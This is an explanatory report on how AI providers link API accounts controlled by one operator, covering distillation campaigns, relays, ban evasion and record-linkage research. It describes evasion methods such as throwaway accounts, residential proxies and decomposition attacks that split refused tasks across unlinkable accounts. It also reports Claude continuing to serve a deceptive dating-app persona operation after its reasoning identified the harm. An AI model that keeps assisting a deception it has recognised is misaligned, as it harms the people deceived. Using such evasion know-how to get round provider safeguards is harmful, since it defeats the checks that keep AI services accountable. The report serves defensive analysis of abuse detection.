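# Linking AI API accounts run by one operator: what alias resolution and Sybil detection can and cannot show

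## Why one operator uses many AI accounts, and what the provider can see

Companies that run AI models and sell access to them (providers) apply their limits and rules to accounts, but one person or organisation (an operator) can control many accounts. Linking accounts means inferring from the provider's records which ones the same operator controls. Researchers have studied a similar problem on social networks for about two decades. Alias resolution is the task of determining whether two profiles belong to one person, and Sybil detection is the task of finding fake profiles that someone has made in bulk.

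A 2025 case shows why linking accounts is hard. A Russian-speaking malware developer used ChatGPT to develop a Windows program that steals passwords, and hid it inside a fake copy of an aiming tool for video games. According to OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), the developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. One conversation was about a failing web request in a snippet of code, a routine programming question. Others were more suspicious, such as a question about making Microsoft's antivirus software ignore certain files. OpenAI banned the accounts. It credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with finding them but does not explain how it linked them.

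### Accounts, keys and organisations

A person who chats with a model in a browser signs in to an account. Software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface) and sends each request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the paying business customer is an organisation, and it can sort its keys into workspaces for separate projects or teams. Anthropic's *Workspaces* gives a default maximum of 1,000 workspaces per organisation. OpenAI calls its equivalent a project, and *Managing projects in the API platform* gives a default maximum of 2,000.

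These layers determine whether an extra key adds capacity. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets caps on requests and spending for the whole organisation. OpenAI sets limits per organisation and project, not per user, and Google counts requests to its Gemini models per project, not per key. An Anthropic customer who creates ten keys in one organisation therefore gains no capacity. An operator who wants to evade the limits needs accounts that look to the provider like separate customers.

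An agent is a program in which a model works through a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. An operator can run hundreds of agents on one key or give each agent its own, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of accounts. Anthropic also applies its limits on hosted agents to the whole organisation, so all of a customer's programs together may send 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar resources. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested agents that take a new key for each task and, for simplicity, treated each key as one account.

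### Motives for splitting use

The most obvious reason to use many accounts is to get more capacity, although opening new ones is a poor way to do it. An organisation can spend up to $500 a month on Anthropic's Start tier and up to $200,000 on its Scale tier, so an operator would need 400 Start organisations to match one at Scale. New organisations may begin with an even lower limit in an evaluation tier, which Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud.

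Free credit reverses that arithmetic because only new accounts receive it. In July 2026 Okta, which sells sign-in software, described a relay, a service that forwards many customers' requests through a pool of accounts it controls. This relay filled its pool with accounts carrying bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and charged 5 to 15% of the official price. A status page that its operators had left open by mistake listed 881 users. Okta has a commercial interest in making fraudulent sign-ups look like a serious problem, but the count came from the relay's own server.

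Some operators use another account to return after a ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids this, whether they open a new account or borrow an existing one. Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI block a single user. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks developers to make sure that a blocked user cannot simply open another account with the app. These accounts are used one after another, so a method that looks for accounts active at the same time will miss them.

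Other operators want to get around a regional restriction. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and relays serve the customers who still want it.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits customers from doing it with Claude's answers without permission. A distillation campaign needs many answers, and spreading the requests across many accounts keeps each account's volume low. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a volume one working programmer could reach.

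The remaining motive is to split a harmful project across accounts so that no single account shows all of it. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse when asked for them outright. The tasks break down into 365 pieces, about four each, and the service supplies every piece when it is requested alone. A monitor can combine four requests that come from one account, but if they come from four accounts that nothing connects, each account looks like an ordinary customer.

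### Ordinary reasons for several accounts

Many customers hold several accounts without breaking any rule. A person may have one for work and another for home. A company may separate testing from its live product, or give each department its own budget. Anthropic allows one organisation per email address in its developer console, so a consultant who wants separate organisations for two clients has to register with two addresses, and in account records this resembles someone returning after a ban.

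Their traffic can look suspicious as well. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of a company whose scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar found that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller when monitoring covers only the questions. Anthropic's policy, at least as worded, allows for such cases because it prohibits multiple accounts when the purpose is to avoid detection, get around safeguards or send material that the rules already prohibit. A provider's records do not include the operator's purpose, so the provider has to infer it.

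### Control, coordination and combined answers

Discussions of linked accounts often conflate three questions: whether the accounts share a controller, whether they behave in a coordinated way (alike, or in step with one another), and whether one party combines the answers they receive. The cases below show that the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

| Case | One controller? | Coordinated behaviour? | Answers combined? |
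|---|---|---|---|
| A company gives ten teams a key each, for ten unrelated products | Yes | No | No |
| A company spreads one queue of jobs over ten keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Students ask about the same homework the night before it is due | No | Yes | No |
| A relay serves customers who do not know each other | Yes, the relay | Perhaps in timing, not in content | Not by the customers |
| Friends use their own accounts in different weeks and paste the answers into a shared file | No | No | Yes |
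| The malware author of 2025 | Yes | Little, with one account in use at a time | Yes |

The students are a case of benign coordination, meaning similar or synchronised behaviour that has an innocent cause. In the relay's case, one organisation does control the accounts, and a provider may ban them for that alone, but it would be wrong to conclude that the people behind the requests are working together. A relay's customer can also combine answers from accounts it does not control. Anthropic describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The relay controlled those accounts, and the laboratory that gathered the answers only bought access to them.

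Sun and colleagues define a linkable group as a set of requests that the service can connect to what looks like one user, and an access coalition as the party that can put all the answers it receives into one store. A coalition can use many linkable groups, as the malware author may have hoped to do. Several coalitions can also share a single group, as happens with an account in a relay's pool.

Which question matters depends on the rule being enforced. For ban evasion and the abuse of free credit, the provider needs to know who controls the accounts, while for distillation and harmful projects split across accounts, it needs to know who receives the answers. Coordination breaks no rule by itself, but because it is often the easiest of the three to observe, it can be mistaken for proof of the other two.

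### The evidence a provider holds

Identity and payment details are the most direct evidence. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers consumers but not business customers of the API, lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information among the data the company collects. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that a revision in force since July 2026 adds identity verification. Some of these details are stronger evidence than others. Two accounts that pay with the same card are probably connected, but a new email address is very easy to get, as the malware author's habits show.

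The same policy also lists network and device records, including the IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), device type, operating system, browser and time zone. These records can expose crude bulk registration. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up with one AI video company from only 251 IP addresses, about 400 per address. But a shared address can mislead, because everyone in an office or a university hall may use the same one. A relay creates the opposite problem by putting its own servers between the customer and the provider. A program that calls the API from a rented server has no browser settings to compare.

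The provider can also see the content of the requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary on its own, but the company became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider that examines accounts one at a time will not find this pattern.

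Timing is a less obvious clue. The provider can see when each request arrived and when its answer finished. In Khilar's example, eight workers (copies of a program that each wait for one answer before sending the next request) share forty keys through a dispatcher, the client software that chooses a key for each request. Whichever keys it chooses, at most eight are busy at once. The number of busy keys hardly changes, because a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. For forty independent customers, it would rise and fall. Khilar's experiments also included a legitimate company with four workers and ten keys, which produced the same kind of pattern as a campaign, so timing can show that keys share machinery but not why they share it.

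Links between accounts are the scarcest evidence. A social network records friendships, but API customers don't befriend one another, so a provider has to construct links from what two accounts share, such as a payment card, an address or a run of similar prompts. Developers can also attach identifiers for their end users, which might add some links. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and Anthropic offers a comparable optional field that it may use to detect abuse. Both companies want the identifier in a disguised form, without names or email addresses. If two developers disguise the same person's email address differently, their identifiers will not match, and a dishonest developer can send any identifier it likes.

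None of these records covers what happens to an answer after the provider delivers it. A provider may find good evidence of shared control and can often measure coordination, but it has to infer whether one party combined the answers, or learn this from an outside source.

### Terms and error measures

A Sybil account is one of many accounts that a single operator creates and presents as belonging to different users. A company that openly holds ten keys in its own name has no Sybil accounts, because it doesn't pretend that the keys belong to different users. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman whose psychiatrist diagnosed multiple personalities.

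Alias resolution means deciding whether two accounts have the same controller, usually by comparing their writing, activity times or contacts. Neither account has to be fake, since a person's work and home accounts are also aliases.

Homophily is the tendency of linked accounts to be alike, or to carry the same label. Friends on a social network tend to resemble one another in age and interests, and fake profiles tend to be linked to other fake profiles. Many detection methods start from a few labelled accounts and extend the labels to their neighbours, which works only as far as homophily holds. How far it holds among API accounts depends on the type of link. Accounts that share a payment card may well have the same operator, but those on the same university network may have nothing else in common.

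The false-alarm rate and precision both describe how well such methods perform. Suppose that a provider has 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to one operator and 980 to innocent customers, and that a test flags 15 of the operator's accounts and 10 innocent ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the test flags, here 10 out of 980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. So a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong about four in ten of the accounts it flags, and precision falls further as true cases become rarer. Both measures also depend on what counts as a case, which may be an account or a pair of accounts. Khilar's study of queries counts whole weeks, with a target of raising an alarm in no more than 1% of the weeks that contain no campaign.

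AUC measures how well a method ranks cases, before anyone sets a threshold for flagging them. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random false one. Suppose two of the operator's accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent accounts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The operator's account scores higher in five of the six possible pairings with an innocent account, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A method with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms if the provider sets the threshold too low.

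## Cases that AI companies have disclosed

Most public knowledge about linked AI accounts comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. Anthropic has published the most detail. It infers that certain accounts belong together and, separately and from different evidence, that a particular organisation is behind them.

### How Anthropic tied accounts to three laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 24,000 accounts to three Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with more than 150,000 exchanges (each a request and its answer). Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods across the accounts. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which software spreads work over several accounts. This evidence links the accounts to one another but not to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers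 at DeepSeek using request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, collected more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, using hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes. Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. It again identified the company from metadata, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

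MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three, at more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed it through metadata and the servers involved, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Unrelated customers also try new models on release day, so the switch is strong evidence of a common operator only if ordinary accounts moved more slowly, and Anthropic gives no figure for those accounts.

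For the three campaigns together, Anthropic also cites matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same actors on their platforms. It claims "high confidence" in each attribution. It doesn't reveal which metadata fields it compared or how often they match by chance, so outsiders cannot estimate an error rate from that claim. Of the clues it lists, a shared payment card is probably the best for linking accounts. Synchronised timing is weaker, because legitimate companies produce it too.

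The number of accounts is also hard to interpret. Laboratories reached Claude through relays, and one relay ran more than 20,000 accounts. Anthropic does not say whether those are among the 24,000. If they are, most of the accounts belonged to a reseller that also had other customers, and we can infer little from the total about how many accounts any laboratory used.

### Traffic per account in the later campaigns

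Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It gives volumes for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
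| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The account figures often cover a shorter period than the exchange figures beside them, so dividing one column by the other would mislead. Where Anthropic gives both for the same period, daily use per account varies widely. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 a day. Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a program that cleaned up Claude's written reasoning. If all of them came from the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 280 a day.

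A provider that investigated only accounts with more than 500 exchanges a day would have caught Alibaba's average account but missed the other three laboratories' average accounts. A threshold low enough to catch Moonshot's average account would also catch many people who use Claude for ordinary work.

Alibaba's accounts were in two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (services that pass traffic through household internet connections). These measures make it harder to link accounts by registration details, because that method relies on one operator reusing a card, an address or a connection. But each request carried a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering, so that Alibaba could save the reasoning as training data. A string that recurs in millions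 of requests could connect accounts even if they used different cards, although Anthropic does not say that it found the pool this way. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

### Relays between the laboratory and the provider

Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic concludes that several organisations often use the same relay networks, so finding the relay is not enough to identify who sent a given request. It says it uses metadata and irregular activity to find relay accounts, then tries to attribute the traffic to an organisation so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

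Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers believed they were using Kimi. One of these customers was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. Moonshot saved at least part of the traffic and used it for training. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from people using certain coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their conversations and replayed them to Claude later.

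It is hard to tell from the content of these requests that they are being used for distillation, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. The prompts would not all concern one narrow ability, unlike those in the campaigns Anthropic described in February. Most of the 5,380 accounts in the Moonshot case appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so their location did not reveal the customer either.

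SenseTime obtained some of its data without sending the original requests at all. It bought transcripts from vendors, who had them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. Linking accounts cannot uncover a buyer of this kind, since the buyer has no account in the records. (SenseTime did use Claude to write the software that processed the data, so it was not invisible altogether.)

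Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own relay through a shell company. The relay offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. This inference is weaker than the metadata evidence from February, because an ordinary reseller in China would also concentrate on models that its customers can't buy directly.

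Relays can also make payment evidence misleading. According to Anthropic, they often run on stolen API keys that belong to legitimate companies. The billing details are then those of the theft victim, so a provider that banned every account with those details would ban the victim's own accounts.

### Other companies and the US government

Google's February 2026 threat report describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. One prompt instructed Gemini to reason in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and says its systems recognised the attack in real time. In its summary of the results, Google gives the number of prompts but not the number of accounts, so the case is evidence more about detecting a kind of request than about linking customers.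 In a shorter announcement, Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies "all over the world" and said it had disabled the associated accounts. Anthropic's cases all concern Chinese laboratories.

OpenAI also said in February that it had been a victim of distillation. Lawfare's comparison of the three companies' statements gives figures for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI. OpenAI's disclosure of the 2025 malware case is more informative, although it doesn't explain how the company linked the accounts.

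*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning issued in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies describe traffic that runs through model developers' own APIs, cloud companies and aggregators, services that offer many models through one connection and strip out details about the user. Some operators switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks the first. The agencies also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

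The agencies recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual customers with the throughput of a large business. A provider can check these signs one account at a time, but none of them establishes that two accounts share an operator. For linking accounts, the agencies advise model developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare their records, because an operator that divides its traffic among them may look unremarkable to each.

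The advisory adds little independent support for Anthropic's attributions because it describes no separate evidence. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and abilities that each company targeted but don't explain how investigators connected the traffic to the company. Either the dates or the list of models in the DeepSeek entry is also wrong, because NSA, CISA and FBI place the collection between late 2024 and mid-2025 but include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, among the source models.

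### Misuse that no single exchange reveals

A large distillation campaign has some chance of standing out because of its volume, but fraud can be harder to detect. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a Chinese app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and was using Claude to pose as people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking only to humans.

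Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says the deception and the money-making "were not visible from inside any exchange". The harm became clear only in combination with facts from outside the conversations, such as how the studio advertised the apps and charged for messages. In the few sampled conversations where Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, it still kept answering in character.

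The studio also divided the work among AI companies. One non-Anthropic model suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to make video calls, and another generated pictures. Each company held only part of the evidence, and Anthropic passed relevant details to the others.

To end the operation, Anthropic banned what it calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations", along with accounts that belonged to the studio's employees. It doesn't explain how it linked them, but it says that nearly all the accounts were connected to Chinese relay networks, and it lists a US server through which the studio's API traffic passed. A shared exit point like this can link accounts even when each conversation seems harmless, but if the exit point is a relay, it may also link the studio's accounts to those of unrelated users.

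A biology investigation began when Anthropic's automated filter blocked a single request, a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. The application mentioned a military research institute, and it led investigators to a platform through which dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries reached Claude. Part of its traffic went through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic kept no copy of that content. The platform's developers also built a way to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's records would lack the most sensitive part of a project.

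Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to continue development. Meanwhile, the platform's users still reached Claude through the zero-retention route.

Anthropic does identify the link for another biology account, whose operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm (a business that creates accounts in bulk) also used. The farm served as a seed, an account or group of known status from which a search for others can begin. But the account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on poxviruses. The shared proxies were evidence about whoever ran the relay, not about what that customer intended.

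### Claims about speed and false alarms

In October 2026 Anthropic reported progress against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, specifies what the company measured: the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.)

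The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is especially useful for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of the reasoning.

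Much of the October defence protects that reasoning without depending on knowing who controls an account. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. According to Anthropic's help pages, several recent models can reread a block of encrypted reasoning only for the account that created it or an account linked to that one. This makes it harder for a distiller to carry transcripts over to a new account after a ban. It also gives honest customers with several accounts a reason to want them linked.

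许 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. The two-hour figure describes the fastest cases, and it would be more useful to know the typical time and how much data an operator collects before the ban. The dating and biology cases suggest that whether an operator returns matters as much as how quickly the first ban comes, and the time taken to close one account doesn't measure whether the operator returns.

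Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for a two-stage classifier that decides whether a request is trying to extract reasoning. This rate does not measure how often Anthropic wrongly links two accounts. Even a rate that low could mean many wrongly blocked requests. If a provider received 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 were extraction attempts, and its classifier caught them all, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also block about 10,000 innocent requests. Only one block in eleven would be correct. Anthropic has not said what share of its traffic is distillation, so the share of its blocks that are correct could be far higher.

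These mistakes cost customers money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if that safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and accounts that keep sending such requests face tighter limits. 许 notes that the company acknowledges the effect on legitimate users. Stricter sign-up checks and appeals against mistaken bans also raise problems.

### Limits of the disclosures as evidence

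These reports include only operators who were caught. The links they describe come from shared payment methods, proxies already known from another case, or metadata that matched a public profile. Operators who avoid such mistakes would be less likely to appear in a report, so the reports are not evidence that most operators make them.

The same problem affects the totals. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, while the five campaigns in the September table add up to about 190 million. Distillation may have grown that much, but better detection would also raise the count, and the reports cover different periods. The claimed fall of 90 to 99% may be overstated, because Anthropic can measure only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers switched to methods it doesn't recognise, the measured amount would fall while they continued to collect data.

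Anthropic has a practical reason to withhold its methods, since operators would use the details to avoid detection, but this means nobody outside the company can test them. The February post and the distillation chapter of the September report give no rate of wrong attributions and describe no trial on accounts whose controllers were known in advance. Corroboration from other companies may be good evidence, but Anthropic does not name those companies or describe what they saw.

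Anthropic also has an interest in the policy debate. Its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. TechInformed cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, who suggested that the company may have timed the post to help build that case. In April the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, and *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. This political context affects which cases a company publishes and how it describes them, but it doesn't make the account evidence false.

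Anthropic's commercial interests are mixed. It competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it wants other providers to adopt similar defences so that distillers don't move to a less protected model. But distillers also pay for what they use, so a company concerned only with short-term sales would have reason to find fewer of them. 许 reports that Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away.

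Anthropic's February post and its September chapter on distillation include no reply from any of the laboratories they name. A reply would matter in the case of MiniMax's alleged shell company, because MiniMax could dispute that it owns the relay, or accept ownership and dispute the relay's purpose, and the two answers would call for different evidence. To contest the links between accounts, an accused company would need the underlying records, which Anthropic has not published.

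## Experiments on matching two accounts to one person

Anthropic's reports describe no trial on accounts whose controllers were known, but researchers have run such trials on forums and social networks for more than twenty years. The results vary widely, partly because the researchers determined who controlled the accounts in different ways.

### How to score a pair of accounts

The basic method of alias resolution comes from record linkage, the task of finding entries in two files, such as two hospital registers, that describe the same person. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) describes a model that classifies each pair of records as a match, a non-match or a case with too little evidence to decide.

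The first step is to choose which pairs to compare. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts, so a program usually compares only accounts that share something easy to look up in an index, such as a payment card or an unusual word. Sharing such a detail proves little about whether two accounts belong to the same person. *Linking Graph Entities with Multiplicity and Provenance* (Liu, Kwashie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a man called Pete and a woman who has a friend called Peter. An index might pair them because the names are similar, but they are obviously different people. The program can also miss true pairs, because it never compares accounts that share nothing in the index.

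The program then compares each candidate pair feature by feature. For each feature, it uses *m*, the probability of the observed result if the two records belong to the same person, and *u*, the probability of that result if they don't. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free record-linkage program, uses date of birth as an example. Two records of one person show the same date about 98% of the time, and data errors cause the mismatches. Two strangers whose ages fall within a 30-year range share a date of birth about 0.01% of the time. Agreement is therefore about 9,800 times as likely for a true match as for a false one.

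The program takes the logarithm of each such ratio, so that it can add the evidence from different features:

match weight = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + log₂(m₁ / u₁) + log₂(m₂ / u₂) + …

Here λ is the share of all pairs that are true matches. A shared date of birth adds about 13.3 to the weight, and different dates subtract about 5.6. In a worked example from Splink, the starting weight is −6.67, meaning about one pair in a hundred matches. Forename, surname and email address add 4.74, 6.49 and 8.00, while date of birth and city subtract 1.97 and 1.12. The total, M, is about 9.5, which the formula 2^M / (1 + 2^M) converts to a probability of 99.9%.

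Next, the user sets a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Finally, the program joins the matched pairs into groups. If account A matches B and B matches C, the simplest rule puts all three together, even if A and C look nothing alike.

### Names, habits and contacts

Halimi and Ayday (2020), in *Efficient Quantification of Profile Matching Risk in Social Networks Using Belief Propagation*, show how a program can compare social media profiles in this way. The program counts the single-character changes needed to turn one user name into the other. It converts stated locations to coordinates and measures the distance between them. It also compares the times of recent posts and the mix of topics each user writes about. Halimi and Ayday then fit a statistical model to pairs of profiles already known to belong to the same person or to different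 people, to find how much weight to give each feature.

Their program looks for the best one-to-one matching between two networks, so each profile gets at most one partner. This suits people who have one profile on each network, but not an operator with 50 accounts on a single service, where every account has 49 correct partners.

A person who adopts a new name may keep the same associates, so contacts can help identify them when names don't match. Hsiung (2004), in *Alias Detection in Link Data Sets*, found that spelling and contacts together worked better than either alone on three real data sets. Korula and Lattanzi (2013), in *An efficient reconciliation algorithm for social networks*, use only contacts. Their program starts from seeds, which are people whose accounts on both networks are already known. For every other pair of accounts, it counts the matched contacts the two share. If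 each account is the other's best candidate and the count is high enough, the program matches them and uses the match in the next round. A threshold of two or three shared contacts gave very high precision in their experiments.

Korula and Lattanzi prefer to match accounts by contacts partly because anyone can copy a victim's profile, but an impostor would struggle to acquire the victim's friends. An operator with hidden accounts instead wants them to look unrelated, and accounts with no contacts in common already do.

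Bhattacharya and Getoor's *Collective Entity Resolution in Relational Data* develops a method called collective resolution, which uses one match as evidence for the next. Their example is a set of four scientific papers. Three list a Wang and an Ansari among their authors, and the fourth lists a Wang with a Chen and a Li. A program that compared only names would probably merge all four Wangs. Theirs starts with the most likely matches, and because Ansari is an uncommon name, it merges the three Ansaris first. The three Wangs who wrote with Ansari are then known to share a co-author, which is evidence that they are one person. The fourth Wang has no such link. One of the other papers also lists a Chen, but that name is too common to be strong evidence.

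For a provider, a payment card could serve the same role as Ansari. Once the provider has used a card to match two accounts, anything that one of them shares with a third account is evidence about both. But if the first match is wrong, for instance because someone stole the card, the error affects later matches too.

### Tests on one person's posts split in two

To measure accuracy, researchers need accounts whose controllers they know, but people with secret second accounts rarely disclose them. Novak, Raghavan and Tomkins (2004), in *Anti-Aliasing on the Web*, therefore made test cases from 100 people who had each written at least 100 posts on a message board about the Laci Peterson murder case. They divided each person's posts at random into two sets of 50, about 3,000 words each, and treated the sets as two aliases. They also removed signatures and quoted text, which could have revealed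 the match.

Novak and colleagues' program estimates, from word frequencies, how likely it is that the author of one text would have produced another. For each alias it ranked the other 199, and the true partner came first 88% of the time. When it had to divide all 200 aliases into pairs, it correctly paired the aliases of 91 of the 100 original users. It paired 66 correctly using only misspellings and 12 using only punctuation. The method worked best when they replaced 98% of each alias's word frequencies with the average for all users. Otherwise, a few rare words outweighed everything else.

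People also tend to post at regular times. An experiment on the Irish forum boards.ie again split each person's posts at random into two aliases, this time for the forum's most active users of 2007. For each alias, a program looked for the other one by posting times (such as hour, weekday and month), writing style, or both. The table shows how often the program ranked the correct alias first.

| Number of users | Posting times | Writing style | Both |
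|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 89.6% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| 4,000 | 70.6% | 44.6% | 75.4% |

Accuracy fell as the pool grew because there were more wrong candidates, and probably also because the added users had written fewer posts.

Both experiments are easier than the real task. The two halves of a random split come from the same months, when the person had the same job and the same holidays. The person also wrote both halves under one name, without trying to hide anything. Someone who abandons an account in spring and opens another in autumn gives a program less to compare. Results are lower even for people who openly use two sites. A program that combined words and posting times matched the Twitter and Facebook accounts of 31% of 5,612 people, all of whom had publicly linked both accounts from a Google Plus profile.

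Novak and colleagues also tried their program on 400 aliases that they had not split. It produced 58 groups of two or more. Seven were obvious from the names, such as "deli princess" and "deli princess2". The researchers examined 12 of the less obvious groups by hand and judged nine correct and two wrong, with one undecided. Their check was not fully independent, because they relied partly on the same kinds of clues as the program, such as similar vocabulary and missing apostrophes. They could not estimate how many pairs the program had missed.

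### Real second accounts

In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) call any account a sockpuppet if its controller has at least one other. The word usually has a narrower meaning, an extra account that someone uses to pose as another person in a discussion. The researchers studied nine online communities, including the comment sections of CNN and Fox News. Disqus, which hosted the comments, gave them records of 2.9 million users with anonymised IP addresses.

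Kumar and colleagues had no labelled sockpuppets, so they used a rule to identify them. The rule paired two accounts if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. To avoid mistaking a shared connection for a shared controller, they excluded the busiest 5% of addresses and the 5% of accounts that had used the most addresses. The rule identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of which were pairs.

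The researchers then trained a program to recognise sockpuppets by their activity, their writing and other users' reactions. It was only moderately good at telling a single sockpuppet from an ordinary account, with an AUC of 0.68. It did much better, with an AUC of 0.91, when it was given a known sockpuppet and had to choose its partner from two accounts.

The higher figure probably overstates how well the program recognises a shared controller. Activity features alone gave an AUC of about 0.86, and one of them was how often two accounts commented in the same threads, which overlaps with the labelling rule's requirement that they post in the same discussions. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing ordinary accounts that joined similar discussions, but the program may still have partly learned the labelling rule.

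Some labels may also be wrong, because a couple who often comment on the same news stories from their home connection would satisfy the rule. The rule also cannot find accounts that someone uses once and drops, as the malware developer of 2025 did.

Many of the sockpuppets did not seem to be deceiving anyone. The display names were nearly identical in 403 groups and clearly different in 947. People also seemed to take less care over details that other users could not see. Sockpuppets' display names were 25% more similar than those of random pairs, and their email addresses were 50% more similar. This helps a provider, which sees the registration details, but an operator hiding from the provider has more reason to vary them.

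### Re-identification with language models

The older methods need structured information, such as word counts or posting times. A language model can read ordinary posts and pick out facts about the writer, such as a profession, a home town and an unusual hobby. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built a matching program around this ability in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026).

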